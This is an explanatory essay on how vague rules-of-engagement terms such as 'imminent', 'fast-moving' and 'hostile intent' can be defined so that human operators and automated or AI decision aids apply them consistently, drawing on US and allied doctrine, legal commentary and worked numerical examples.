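# Defining "imminent", "fast-moving" and other vague threat terms for joint human-machine decisions

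## Why loose threat words cause trouble when a machine shares the decision

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where and how a military may use force. They rely on ordinary words to describe an attack as "imminent", a pilot as showing "hostile intent" or an aircraft as "fast-moving". People learn to apply such words through training and by watching what happens around them. Armed forces now share some decisions about using force with machines, which may be rule-based weapon systems, software agents or language models. A machine needs a criterion for each word, either written by a person or learned from data, and its sensors measure different things from those a person sees. The problem is how to get people and machines to apply the same word to the same cases.

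*Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) illustrates this problem with an example from air defence. An operator and a software agent watch an airspace together. Their display shows track 313, the system's running record of the estimated position and motion of an aircraft that may be hostile. The agent concludes that a friendly interceptor, hawk1, should identify the aircraft by eye, but the operator wants hawk1 on a combat air patrol, a more routine job. The agent may assign identification tasks by itself, the operator may override it, and only the operator may order a lethal intercept.

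The disagreement could have several causes. The operator may not have noticed track 313, or may know that friendly forces have already targeted it and expect it to be gone soon. Or new tactics may require crews to ignore aircraft that are not pointed at friendly forces, while the agent still follows an older doctrine of identifying whatever hawk1 can reach. The disagreement looks the same in each case, with the operator choosing a patrol and the agent choosing an identification. Wray and colleagues also warn that if the operator makes a rule for "fast-moving threats" and the agent has no definition of that category, the rule may go wrong without either partner noticing.

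### Where the words come from

The United States publishes enough of its rules to show how they work. According to *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a US Army handbook for military lawyers, the secretary of defense approves standing rules that cover all US operations abroad, along with air and sea defence at home. The commander responsible for a region adds measures for a particular mission. A subordinate task force commander can add more, such as a restriction on artillery fire at targets that no observer can see. Units receive the resulting rules as a message, and individual soldiers get a summary on a pocket card. Tobias Vestner, in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes similar cards as common practice among modern armed forces. The US standing rules date from June 2005 and were still current when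 the handbook appeared. Their enclosures on air and maritime operations are secret, so outsiders cannot read all the guidance a ship's crew has.

US forces may respond in self-defence to either a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force that is already happening, including force that directly obstructs the mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force. A witness or a sensor can detect a hostile act, such as a missile launch, because it has already begun. Judging hostile intent requires predicting what somebody will do next, and that prediction depends on the meaning of "imminent", which the US rules leave to an assessment of all the facts known at the time. Forces can also engage without finding either one if a competent authority has declared the opponent a hostile force. They then have to identify whether a target, such as an aircraft,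 belongs to that force.

The handbook's drafting advice explains much of why the words stay loose. Rules should be easy to understand, remember and apply under stress, so drafters should avoid heavy qualification. A pocket card should use short sentences and common words, with one idea per sentence. The card will be little help in a crisis, because soldiers won't have time to read it and will have to rely on principles absorbed in training.

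In that training, soldiers first explain "hostile act" and "hostile intent" in their own words to a sergeant. The squad then goes through a staged encounter, such as a checkpoint, where role players move from verbal abuse to spitting, then to blows, and finally to a knife, a club or a gun. Instructors may also teach a criterion missing from the rules, that an immediate threat of death or grievous injury is the kind of hostile intent that justifies deadly force. Soldiers therefore learn much of the terms' working meaning from the exercises, and the written rule serves as a reminder. A machine that receives only the written rule misses most of that meaning.

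People agree on what these words mean more because they have trained together than because they are human. According to the same handbook, partner nations in a coalition often understand the right of self-defence differently. Engineers can train a machine on scenarios too, but the machine has to receive them through its own sensors, and somebody first has to label each one "hostile intent" or "not hostile intent".

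### Three ways of sharing the decision

How much damage a loose word can do depends on who acts on it.

In one arrangement, the machine advises by detecting, ranking and pointing out objects, and the operator picks the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The weapon may still find, track, identify and prioritise targets. The operator can check every candidate the machine puts forward, but no others. A track that falls outside the machine's definition of "fast-moving" may be ranked so low that nobody looks at it.

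In another arrangement, the machine selects and engages targets while an operator watches and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches this to the phrase "human on the loop", and the advising machine to "human in the loop". The supervising operator has to spot a mismatch in meaning before the weapon fires, which can be hard. The directive exempts supervised systems from its special senior review when they defend manned bases and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, which will give the operator only moments to think.

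A machine may also act within limits that people set beforehand, with no one watching each engagement. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons at every level of autonomy to finish an engagement within the time frame and area that commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or request the operator's input. Vestner's Lieber Institute article proposes using rules of engagement to set such limits: permitted zones, lists of tasks, time checks and the form of human control. Most of these are defined by coordinates or times, which is why they suit a machine. But Vestner also wants rules under which a system flags "unexpected events", and "unexpected" is as loose a word as "hostile". Someone has to define it before the system is activated, because no one will be at hand to correct a misreading afterwards.

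The same hardware can be used in more than one arrangement. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", though its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. The scene with track 313 also mixes arrangements, because the agent assigns identification tasks under supervision while the operator decides whether to use lethal force.

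US policy leaves room for all three. The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the human-in-the-loop requirement officials often cite does not exist. Policy is moving toward supervision. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine anticipates a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The directive's wording may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*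 reports. As practice moves from advice to supervision, people have to settle more of the meaning of "imminent" before the aircraft appears.

The terms for the machines are imprecise too. Annett, Bitterman and Giordano (2026), in *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, complain that military planners confuse "automatic", "remote" and "autonomous". A commander who hears "autonomous" about a drone that needs a radio link will expect too much of it under jamming. If a drone that can select targets is called "remotely operated", the commander will underestimate what it may do alone.

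### Vague, ambiguous or short of information

A vague term such as "fast-moving" has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Suppose everyone in the control room calls an aircraft at 600 knots fast and one at 100 knots slow. Competent people will hesitate over some speeds in between. A better radar does not help them, because they may know the exact speed and still not know whether to call it fast.

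An ambiguous term has two or more distinct meanings. Wray and colleagues give the example of "the threats on the left", which could mean the left side of the screen or the left of the friendly interceptor. Each meaning may be precise, so the operator and the machine can pick out different aircraft with full confidence. Asking "whose left?" resolves the ambiguity.

Missing information causes a separate problem that doesn't come from the wording. If the operator sends hawk1 on patrol because he or she hasn't noticed the aircraft on track 313, the operator and the machine might still agree completely about what "hostile" means.

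Two simple steps can distinguish these problems. The first is to give both partners the same data. If that ends the dispute, information was missing. Otherwise, the second step is to check which meaning each partner was using. If that settles the dispute, the term was ambiguous. A dispute that remains after both steps probably comes from vagueness (or from a real difference over tactics), and someone with authority has to decide where the line goes. Real cases combine these problems. For example, "fast-moving" is vague about how fast, and ambiguous between speed through the air and speed of approach.

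Official categories can be vague in the same way. Directive 3000.09 lets an operator select "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a target group. In a hypothetical Just Security example, a drone swarm is launched against such a formation twenty minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Knowing exactly where each tank is would not settle whether the swarm may hunt them one by one.

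Some of this looseness is deliberate. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations defended the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" by arguing that the right level changes with the circumstances. The argument is fair and also applies to threat words, since a loosely defined term can cover a case that no drafter foresaw. But it holds only if whoever applies the term can tell what the circumstances require. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman lists three main difficulties for a machine that has to follow the laws of war: variation in meaning, the variety of the rules, and the need to reason about a situation as a whole.

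### What an operational definition contains

An operational definition replaces intuitive judgment with a procedure that specifies what to measure, how to measure it, and which result makes the term apply. For threat words, it needs six parts. The table gives all six for "fast-moving", as judged from a ship under possible attack, using invented numbers.

| Part | Example for "fast-moving" | Trouble if the part is missing |
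|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Closing speed, the rate at which the distance to the defended point shrinks | One partner goes by speed over the ground, the other by speed of approach |
| Instrument | The ship's own radar | Two sensors give two speeds for one aircraft |
| Reference point | The ship | The aircraft closes on the ship and on hawk1 at different rates |
| Threshold | 250 metres per second | Each partner draws a line of its own |
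| Time window | Five seconds without a break | A single noisy reading switches the label on or off |
| Missing data | Keep the last label for two seconds, then ask the operator | The machine goes on using a speed that is out of date |

In symbols, let $r(t)$ be the distance between the aircraft and the ship at time $t$. The closing speed is then $c(t) = -\frac{dr}{dt}$, with the minus sign because the distance is shrinking. With a threshold $\theta$ and a window of length $w$, the aircraft counts as fast-moving at time $t$ if

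$$c(s) \ge \theta \quad \text{for every } s \text{ from } t-w \text{ to } t.$$

Here $\theta$ is 250 metres per second and $w$ is five seconds. An aircraft flying at 300 metres per second, at a right angle to the line between it and the ship, has a closing speed of zero at that moment. This definition would not class it as fast-moving, which many operators would find absurd.

Any two partners who apply the definition to the same radar data will get the same answer, but that answer may not be what the commander had in mind. Somebody also had to choose the threshold of 250, and an aircraft closing at 249 is hardly safer. But a commander who dislikes the crossing-aircraft result can see which part of the definition produced it and change that part.

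The entry for missing data is easy to forget, perhaps because people handle gaps without being told to. An operator who loses sight of an aircraft keeps it in mind and starts to worry. A machine does what its designers specified, and if they didn't specify a response to missing data, its behavior depends on how the code happens to be written.

### Where the partners' understanding comes apart

A definition helps only if both partners have the same version of it and can apply it to what they perceive. Wray and colleagues treat this as a question of common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that partners share and rely on when they act together. They build on a framework by the psychologist Herbert Clark and classify common ground in two ways.

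One way to divide common ground is by time. Initial common ground is what each partner can assume the other brings, such as training and procedures. The events so far are the record of the partners' recent dealings. If the operator has told the agent that track 313 is not hostile, the record should include that fact and its source. The current state is how the partners understand the situation now, including simple inferences from it. For example, a track heading straight for hawk1 at high speed suggests a greater threat.

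The other distinction is the basis on which partners can take something as shared. Some bases are personal to the pair: what they perceive, which joint actions they can take or are taking, and what they remember of working together. Others come from a wider community: common sense, culture, and the facts, procedures and norms of the trade. Norms are particularly hard for machines because people seldom write them down.

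Wray and colleagues crossed the two lines to form a grid and ranked how badly each cell needs work. One of the two problems that stood out was weak initial common ground, above all in tactics and norms, which keep changing in military settings. For human troops, the Army handbook recommends printing a new card in a different colour when the rules change mid-operation, then collecting and destroying the old ones. A machine's definitions need some equivalent, or it will keep identifying aircraft that everyone is supposed to ignore under the new tactics.

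The other acute need concerns the perceptual basis, which is what a partner's senses or sensors, attention and memory give it to judge by. The paper uses "fast-moving threats" as an example of how differences in this basis can spoil the initial common ground. These differences seem negligible between trained human operators, since training teaches them to see situations in similar ways. But an operator and a machine differ in sensory equipment, memory and attention, so a phrase that has worked for years among human crews can fail when one crew member is software.

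The ranking is expert judgement based on the team's decades of building such systems for the military, talks with other specialists, and documents such as procurement requirements. It was not based on an experiment, and track 313 is an invented case modelled on a US research programme about human teams under stress. The team's suggested remedy, a machine that models what its operator knows, is also a hypothesis. Parts of the 2022 assessment have aged. It lists the agent's inability to recall how the team handled a similar problem yesterday as a limit, but agents built on language models can now keep and search such records. The perceptual gap looks more durable, because better reasoning does not turn a radar return into a view from the cockpit. The ranking does not measure how often that difference leads the human and the machine to apply a threat word differently.

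## "Imminent": soon, or the last chance to act

The US definition of hostile intent depends on the word "imminent", so an operator and a machine that use different meanings of it will reach different conclusions about when they may fire, even from the same radar picture. The everyday meaning is "about to happen". Military lawyers and commanders also apply the word to a threat that they have to stop now or not at all, and to a person who has the means to kill and has shown the intention. The word is therefore ambiguous as well as vague, and a threshold in seconds would fix the vagueness without settling which meaning applies.

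### Three meanings

The best-known statement of the time-based meaning comes from Daniel Webster, US secretary of state in the early 1840s. He objected to Britain's 1837 attack on the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was carrying supplies to rebels in Canada, arguing that a state may claim self-defence only if the need is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Christopher Amore recounts the dispute in his 2013 law journal article *Rules of Engagement*. NATO's rules still use some of Webster's wording, defining "imminent" as "manifest, instant and overwhelming", according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016).

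Webster's formula is about more than how little time is left, though. "No choice of means" rules out cases where a warning or an arrest would work. Whether there is a "moment for deliberation" depends on how fast the defender can deliberate. Forty seconds might be too short for a tired crew but more than enough for a computer.

On the last-window reading, a threat is imminent if the defender would lose the chance to stop it by waiting longer, however far off the attack may be. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) gives an example from a US military lawyer who served in eastern Afghanistan. Soldiers see men bringing what look like weapons across the border from Pakistan, at a known transfer point where civilians don't normally go. No troops are nearby, so nobody is in immediate danger. Some commanders would still approve an attack on the men, on the grounds that this may be the last or only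 opportunity to remove a clear threat.

A test of capability and intention treats people as an imminent threat if they can inflict death or serious injury and show that they mean to, regardless of how soon they might act. The US military uses this test in some of its rules, and so does the *Sanremo Handbook*, a model set of rules that the International Institute of Humanitarian Law published in 2009 for any country to use. The test still needs a definition of "capability", because a man with a rifle three kilometres away has a weapon but cannot hit anyone with it from that distance.

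### A state's claim and a unit's claim

Governments and soldiers both speak of self-defence, but they decide on very different scales. A government deciding whether to attack another country or an armed group usually has intelligence reports and some days to think, while a ship's captain may have two minutes to judge one boat. Mail.ru's *«Превентивный удар»* ("Preventive strike") reports that in early 2026 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told a Senate committee that the president always keeps the option of a preventive defensive strike on Iran. Rubio was speaking for the state, and his claim did not help a ship's crew decide which boats to fire on.

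The US standing rules, CJCSI 3121.01B, distinguish these levels of self-defence (Department of Defense, 2023, redacted copy). Unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their own unit and other US forces nearby. Individual self-defence is a subset of unit self-defence, and a commander may limit it. National self-defence covers the country, its forces and sometimes its citizens and commercial property. Collective self-defence covers designated foreign forces, foreign nationals and their property, and only the president or the secretary of defense may authorise it.

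Countries disagree about where a soldier's right of self-defense comes from. Gaston found that France, Germany and Britain derive it from their domestic law, while the United States derives it from the state's own right. The US government's arguments about imminence therefore also apply to its soldiers. In 2011 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, called for a "more flexible understanding" of imminence in dealing with terrorist groups, since they do not mass troops at a border before they strike. That argument suits a government tracking a hidden network better than a sentry who can see a suspicious car.

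Major Eric Montalvo, a Marine Corps lawyer, argues that the loose wording of the 2005 rules followed from this change in national policy after the attacks of September 2001. None of the four earlier versions of the standing rules contained the sentence that imminent need not mean immediate, which fits his argument. But the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic also found the sentence in US rules of May 2000 for troops who helped police with drug operations, so it is older than the policy. The policy may explain why drafters extended it to self-defence abroad.

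### What the 2005 US rules settle

Under the two-sentence definition, whether force is imminent depends on an assessment of all the facts and circumstances known to US forces at the time, and people at any level may make that assessment. The other sentence is "Imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous."

Under this definition, investigators should judge a decision by what the forces knew at the time, not by what came out later. Anyone from a private to an admiral may make the decision, and nobody has to wait until the attack is seconds away. The definition doesn't specify which facts matter, how much weight each deserves or how far in the future an attack may be. It also lacks the quantity, instrument, threshold and time window that an operational definition needs.

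The phrase "known to US forces" becomes ambiguous when a machine is part of the team. Suppose the ship's software has a record of a boat taking the same course every morning, but no operator has looked at it. An operator unaware of the record may honestly judge that an attack is imminent, while the software, using the record, would not classify it that way. The drafters had no reason in 2005 to consider whether such a record counts as "known to US forces", but someone would have to decide that before the operator and the software could share a definition.

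Hostile intent also includes the threat of force to impede a mission, and that part of the definition does not use the word "imminent". The rules treat force as necessary whenever a hostile act or hostile intent exists, so the necessity requirement adds no separate check on timing. That leaves the guidance to warn the other side, and give it a chance to withdraw, when time and circumstances permit. A military lawyer would read these passages in light of the law of armed conflict, but a rule-based program would apply them as written.

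The same document contains separate rules for the use of force, which apply to support for civil authorities inside the United States, land defence of the homeland, and security duties at military installations anywhere. They repeat the two sentences on imminence and add the test of capability and intention. The rules of engagement define hostile intent as the "threat of imminent use of force", but the rules for the use of force define it as the "imminent threat of the use of force", so the threat has to be near rather than the violence itself.

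The clinic points out that the document gives no reason for having two versions. A robot that guards a base abroad and then joins a patrol outside it might need to switch definitions as it leaves. Even the more specific version is only permissive. People who meet both conditions "may be considered" an imminent threat, and the rules do not exclude others.

The 2005 text is probably still in force, though a newer secret version could exist. A revision was due in 2014, but *Rules of Engagement*, the Army handbook chapter, still treated the 2005 version as current in 2020, and the Pentagon released that version in August 2023.

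### Official language in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed guidance that widened what commanders may treat as a threat from drones near military sites in the United States. Newsmax's *Pentagon Allows Drone Defense Beyond US Base Perimeters* (2026) reports that the guidance classes unauthorised drone surveillance of designated sites as a threat in itself, so a commander may act before the drone enters restricted airspace. Surveillance may come weeks before an attack, or no attack may follow. The guidance replaces a forecast of when an attack will come with a test of what the drone is doing, which a machine can apply more easily.

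Language became looser during the war with Iran. Defense News' *Hegseth, Caine lay out Iran goals* (2026) quotes a promise from the war's opening days of "no stupid rules of engagement". The slogan doesn't define any terms, but commanders could take it to mean that their superiors would sooner forgive them for using force too early than for waiting too long.

In May 2026 the United States changed its rules of engagement for forces around the Strait of Hormuz, and two news reports describe the change differently. Mediafax's *Pentagonul schimbă regulile de angajament în Strâmtoarea Ormuz*, a Romanian report citing the US outlet Axios, says forces may attack Iranian fast boats and missile launchers that pose an "immediate threat" to ships in transit. The Yeshiva World's *COUNTDOWN TO CONFLICT*, citing Fox News, quotes a US defence official who says commanders may strike if they see launchers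 moving or missiles "being put on the rails", and who adds, "We don't have to wait. We can anticipate and preempt."

"Immediate" is narrower than "imminent" in American usage, yet the official's examples are broad. Loading a missile onto its rail could fit the last-chance reading, since a crew may have little time to react after the launch. But the official also mentions "targets of opportunity that threaten commercial shipping", a phrase with no time limit. Software based on the Axios phrase would be more restrained than software based on the Fox interview. Neither report reproduces the order, which may be more precise than the officials' descriptions.

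### The dispute over narrowing the word

The Harvard clinic wants the United States to define "imminent" more narrowly. Its researchers interviewed dozens of soldiers, military lawyers and other experts about Afghanistan and Iraq. One Army lawyer told them that the US definition, read literally, "almost goes to infinity". Brigadier General Richard Gross, then the senior lawyer to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said hostile intent would "look different to everybody". This is a problem for engineers as well as civilians, because if trained officers disagree about which cases are imminent, they will label examples for a machine inconsistently.

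The clinic objects that the definition leaves too much to feeling and covers too much. It discusses returning to the wording from before 2005, adopting NATO's definition, or using the capability-and-intention test. NATO's wording would require the threat to be closer in time. The capability test would give soldiers something more concrete to look for, but it has no outer time limit either, so it would do little to narrow the definition.

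Montalvo adds that soldiers can recognize somebody who is about to shoot by what he does. If the attack may be far in the future, they start to judge people by who they appear to be.

Mistaken judgements of hostile intent contributed to civilian deaths, but public data don't show how many, or how many of those deaths a narrower definition of "imminent" would have prevented. Civilian deaths from air strikes fell after commanders in Afghanistan issued orders restricting such strikes, while the US definition did not change. The clinic takes this as proof that better guidance saves lives. The fall in deaths also suggests that the definition may matter less than the orders and training around it.

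Gaston interviewed more than 75 soldiers, lawyers and observers to compare how four countries applied self-defence in Afghanistan.

| Country | Source of a soldier's right | Meaning of "imminent" | Firing before the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The state's right of self-defence | Not necessarily immediate | Soldiers did not think they had to wait |
| France | Domestic criminal law | Virtually simultaneous with the attack | Most soldiers would wait |
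| Germany | Domestic criminal law | Immediate, with force as a last resort | Soldiers waited until the rules changed in 2009 |
| Britain | Domestic law | Immediate | Only as the attacker pulls the trigger, according to a US military lawyer |

These are recollections, not counts of incidents. American units also often served longer tours in areas with heavier fighting, so the definition is only one possible reason they fired sooner.

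European forces could respond to less direct threats if a commander authorised force against hostile intent as a separate, offensive measure. A British training presentation describes rule 421 as permission to attack anyone showing hostile intent "not constituting an imminent attack". The US definition of hostile intent includes imminence. A coalition computer that stored "hostile intent" as a single label would therefore be wrong for one ally or the other.

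The military case for a broad meaning of "imminent" rests on the threats soldiers faced. A bomb under a road or a lookout with a mobile phone gives no warning comparable to a man raising a rifle. One British soldier told Gaston that tighter limits meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". French troops in the Ivory Coast could not respond in self-defence to armed bandits at illegal roadblocks, because the bandits displayed their weapons without pointing them at the troops. A narrow rule can also stop soldiers from protecting civilians. But some of these troops lacked a separate authority to use force, which a government can grant without changing the meaning of "imminent".

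Amore's argument supports a broad definition of "imminent" less directly. He describes the 2009 ambush at Ganjgal, in Afghanistan, where four trapped Marines died after superiors refused their requests for artillery because a village was too close. He concludes that commanders should never tailor rules at the expense of self-defence. This is a strong example against withholding help from people under fire, but it does not bear on how early a soldier may shoot first, since the enemy at Ganjgal was already attacking.

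Germany's experience points to a compromise. Before mid-2009, its soldiers had only the narrow right of self-defence. New rules then let them respond to hostile intent as well, and a commander who served in both periods said they could now fire on people who had not yet fired. Germany kept its narrow definition of self-defence and gave the wider permission a separate name. This separation is useful for a machine because each label can have its own criterion and its own person to approve it. But commanders can withdraw the wider permission, and in Afghanistan they often restricted it, leaving soldiers with the narrow right. Gaston wants outer limits on the American reading, and wants European troops to have more leeway and better protection of the wider permission.

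### A boat 133 seconds away

A simple case shows how far the meanings diverge. A boat is heading for a warship and has to cover another 2,000 metres before it can fire. It moves at a steady 15 metres per second, about 29 knots. If $d$ is the distance to firing range and $v$ is the speed, the time left is

$$T = \frac{d}{v} = \frac{2000}{15} \approx 133 \text{ seconds.}$$

Under a clock rule, an attack is imminent when the time left, $T$, is within a set limit $\tau$, so $T \le \tau$. Under a last-chance rule, it is imminent when $T \le R$, where $R$ is the time the defender needs to stop the boat. A capability-and-intention rule does not use $T$. It requires $C = 1$, meaning the boat can do serious harm, and $I = 1$, meaning its crew has demonstrated the intention to do so.

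| Rule | Distance to firing range at which the attack becomes imminent | Result at 2,000 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clock, 120 seconds | 1,800 m | Not imminent |
| Last chance, for a crew that needs 140 seconds | 2,100 m | Imminent |
| Last chance, for a machine that needs 5 seconds | 75 m | Not imminent |
| Capability and intention | None | Depends on the boat's weapons and its crew's behaviour |

The operator and the machine can both apply the last-chance rule correctly to the same radar data and still give opposite answers, because their response times, $R$, differ. A shared definition therefore has to specify whose response time counts.

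The definition also has to state what the response includes. If the machine needs five seconds but may fire only with the operator's approval, which takes 60 seconds, the pair needs 65 seconds. The attack then becomes imminent 975 metres short of firing range. Allowing another 45 seconds to warn the boat and wait for an answer increases that distance to 1,650 metres. So $R$ depends on both the equipment and who has authority to do what. Moving the same machine from advice to supervised firing would change when an attack counts as imminent, even if the wording of the definition stayed the same.

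The crew in the example has another problem. It needs 140 seconds and has 133, so its last chance went by seven seconds ago. A workable rule needs a margin $m$, so that the alarm comes while there is still time to act:

$$T \le R + m.$$

With a margin of 30 seconds, the crew would get the alarm at 2,550 metres. The margin also has to cover errors in $T$. If the boat speeds up to 20 metres per second, the 133 seconds become 100, and the attack is imminent under the clock rule too.

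The last-chance rule oddly lets slow defenders shoot earlier, so a poorly trained crew may fire sooner than a good one. A captain who leaves the fast machine switched off can truthfully say that the ship needs 140 seconds to respond. One answer is to use the response time of the fastest reliable means on board. It must be reliable because if the machine waits until five seconds remain and then jams, the crew has no time to take over.

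A fast machine, used well, gives the ship about 128 more seconds to call the boat on the radio, fire a warning shot or see whether it turns away. A 2012 US Army handbook, which the Harvard clinic cites, gives similar advice. Soldiers who face an immediate threat and have no alternative should shoot. If the threat is imminent but not immediate, they may shoot but should first consider whether they ought to.

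Armed forces may use the time AI saves to speed up operations rather than to wait. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* quotes revised targeting doctrine in which the Pentagon expects AI to shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle" and "increase the tempo of operations". Under a clock rule, a faster machine would fire sooner after the 120-second mark. The last-chance rule favors waiting, provided that the definition uses the machine's response time and not the crew's.

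An attack boat and a fishing boat moving at the same speed would both give 133 seconds, so none of the timing formulas distinguishes them. $T$ matters only once someone has grounds to expect an attack. A complete rule would therefore combine evidence of capability and intention with one of the time limits.

### An attack with no known hour

The boat is an easy case because it has a speed and a distance. Suppose instead that an armed group in a house is preparing to attack a patrol base. Intelligence officers are confident about the plan and expect the attack within ten days, but don't know the hour.

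The clock rule is almost useless here. If every moment in the ten days is equally likely, the chance that the attack begins in the next 120 seconds is about one in 7,200. Under the rule, the attack will count as "not imminent" until the group sets out, when the defenders may have little time left. A longer limit helps only if someone is willing to choose it, and a ten-day limit would make the attack "imminent" at once, which is not what the word ordinarily means.

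The last-chance rule still works, but it needs a different quantity. What matters is the latest moment $L$ at which the defenders can still stop the attack. If $t$ is the present time and $\Delta$ is the wait until the next opportunity to decide, the attack is imminent when

$$t + \Delta > L.$$

For the boat, $L$ can be calculated as the moment when the time left equals the response time. For the armed group, it depends on forecasts. If the group's members will scatter tonight and the defenders expect to lose them, $L$ is tonight, even though the group's attack may be nine days away. If police can arrest them on the road tomorrow, $L$ is later and the rule does not yet permit a strike. $L$ therefore depends on how good the surveillance is and which alternatives count, and a commander who wants to strike can easily be pessimistic about both.

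The capability-and-intention rule gives the quickest answer. The threat is imminent once the group has weapons and has shown its plan, and it remains imminent until the group gives up. Without an expiry date, a judgement that was correct in the first week could still justify an attack months later.

Gaston describes real cases of this kind. A senior German commander described a known bomb-maker working in a remote area where the roads were so bad that his bomb could not reach any troops for several days. He said the Americans would consider the man a lawful target and the Germans would not. Under the last-chance rule, the Germans would be right if troops could intercept the bomb on the way, and the Americans would be right if troops were likely to lose track of it. In March 2016 a US strike killed an estimated 150 alleged fighters at a training camp of the armed group al-Shabab in Somalia.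 The US justified the strike by citing an imminent attack on forces linked to US troops in the country. Without the intelligence about timing and alternatives, outsiders cannot tell which meaning of "imminent" the decision relied on.

A machine should not apply the boat formula to such a case, because there is no $T$ to calculate. No default number works either, since zero would make every armed group count as an imminent threat and a very large number would exclude them all. A safer entry is "unknown", which sends the case to a person with the authority to decide. That person then has to record why a later chance to act is unlikely.

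## "Hostile intent": inferring a purpose from behaviour

An attack boat and a fishing boat can approach a warship on the same course at the same speed. Radar measures distance and speed, and a second radar can check the first, but no sensor measures what a crew plans to do. The operator and the machine can infer intent only from indicators, which are observable signs that are more common among attackers than among harmless people, such as ignoring radio calls.

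This makes "hostile intent" a different kind of term from "fast-moving". If a commander decides that 250 metres per second counts as fast, an aircraft at 260 is by definition fast for that ship's purposes. The commander can also order the crew to treat every boat within 500 metres as hostile, but the order doesn't change what the people on board are planning. So a criterion for intent can be factually wrong, either by classing a harmless boat as a threat (a false alarm) or by failing to class an attacking boat as one (a miss).

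Crews often don't find out whether they made an error. If the ship sinks the boat, nobody sees what it would have done next. If the boat turns away after a warning shot, it may have been harmless, or it may have been hostile and deterred by the shot. This is a serious problem for training a machine on past encounters, because the records show what the crew decided but only sometimes whether they were right.

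### Act, intent, declared enemy and identification

A hostile act is easier to detect than hostile intent, but documents draw the line between them in different places. The model rules in the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) list laying naval mines as a possible sign of hostile intent. NATO guidance that Gaston collected treats it as a hostile act. A US training example, also from Gaston's study, reads "A vehicle purposefully speeding directly at you is a hostile act." The word "purposefully" still requires a judgement about intent, because a soldier or a camera can detect only the speeding.

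Nobody has to infer intent if a competent authority has declared the opponent a hostile force. The sinking of the Iranian frigate *Dena* may be an example. On March 4, 2026, five days into the war with Iran, the United States announced that one of its submarines had torpedoed the ship as it sailed home from a naval gathering in India. In WBUR's *Is the U.S. fighting a war without rules?* (2026), the former Navy lawyer Mark Nevitt says the attack was probably planned in advance. Iran's foreign minister stressed that the ship was unarmed. If the United States had declared Iran's navy hostile, the submarine's crew needed to establish only whose ship it was.

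"Positive identification" adds to the confusion because it can rest on either of two grounds. Under a US Army handbook cited by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, troops can positively identify someone by linking him to a known enemy group or by judging that he has committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent. The term may therefore mean that troops know who a person is, or only that they think they know what he is about to do. After an air strike in April 2007 that killed at least 25 civilians by Human Rights Watch's count, a US official maintained that all the targets had been "positively identified as hostile". A machine that reports a positive identification should also report which ground it used.

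The Sanremo handbook lets a commander specify how many means of identification a crew needs and in what combination. The options include sight, thermal imaging, a match with a filed flight plan, and the reply from a transponder that marks friendly aircraft. Most of the options help establish what an object is or whom it belongs to. Only "track origin and behaviour" helps much in predicting what the object will do next, and it describes only what the object has already done.

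### What the official lists contain

The maritime part of the Department of Defense's standing rules tells commanders to judge hostile intent from the available information, including intelligence, political and military factors, and technological capabilities. It then warns that "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent" and gives examples, most of which censors removed before release. One surviving fragment states that missile-capable aircraft "may display hostile intent when", and the rest is blank. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether crews receive numbers, such as a distance or an altitude.

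The secrecy is useful because an attacker who knew the list could avoid everything on it. Soldiers told Gaston that Taliban fighters would fire and then drop their weapons because they had learned that some foreign troops would not shoot an unarmed man. An indicator that worked last year may fail once the other side knows about it, and a machine trained on last year's attacks would still rely on it.

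The air rules also include an unredacted list of explanations other than hostile intent. Before firing at an aircraft in self-defence, forces should consider whether it might be a civilian flight, a defector, a lost crew, an aircraft in distress or a hijacked one. Software needs these alternatives as well as signs of hostility, because otherwise it cannot weigh an attack against other explanations. For operations in space, the rules provide a chart of indicators, which may count alone or in combination, and caution that the chart is not a "checklist".

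Besides the test of capability and intention, Cole and colleagues give seven examples of behaviour that may show hostile intent. They too reject the idea of a conclusive checklist, but their examples are public. For each example, the table adds something a machine might detect and one harmless explanation.

| Example in the handbook | What a machine might detect | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
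| Aiming or directing weapons | The direction of a gun, on camera | A crew cleaning or testing the gun |
| Adopting an attack profile | Course, height and speed | An airliner descending to an airport |
| Closing within weapon range | Distance, if it knows the weapon | A shipping lane that runs past the warship |
| Illuminating with radar or a laser | The signal | A crew trying to identify the warship |
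| Passing targeting information | A radio or phone signal | A call home |
| Laying or preparing to lay naval mines | Objects going over the side | Fishing gear |
| Failing to respond to queries or warnings | No reply and no change of course | A broken radio |

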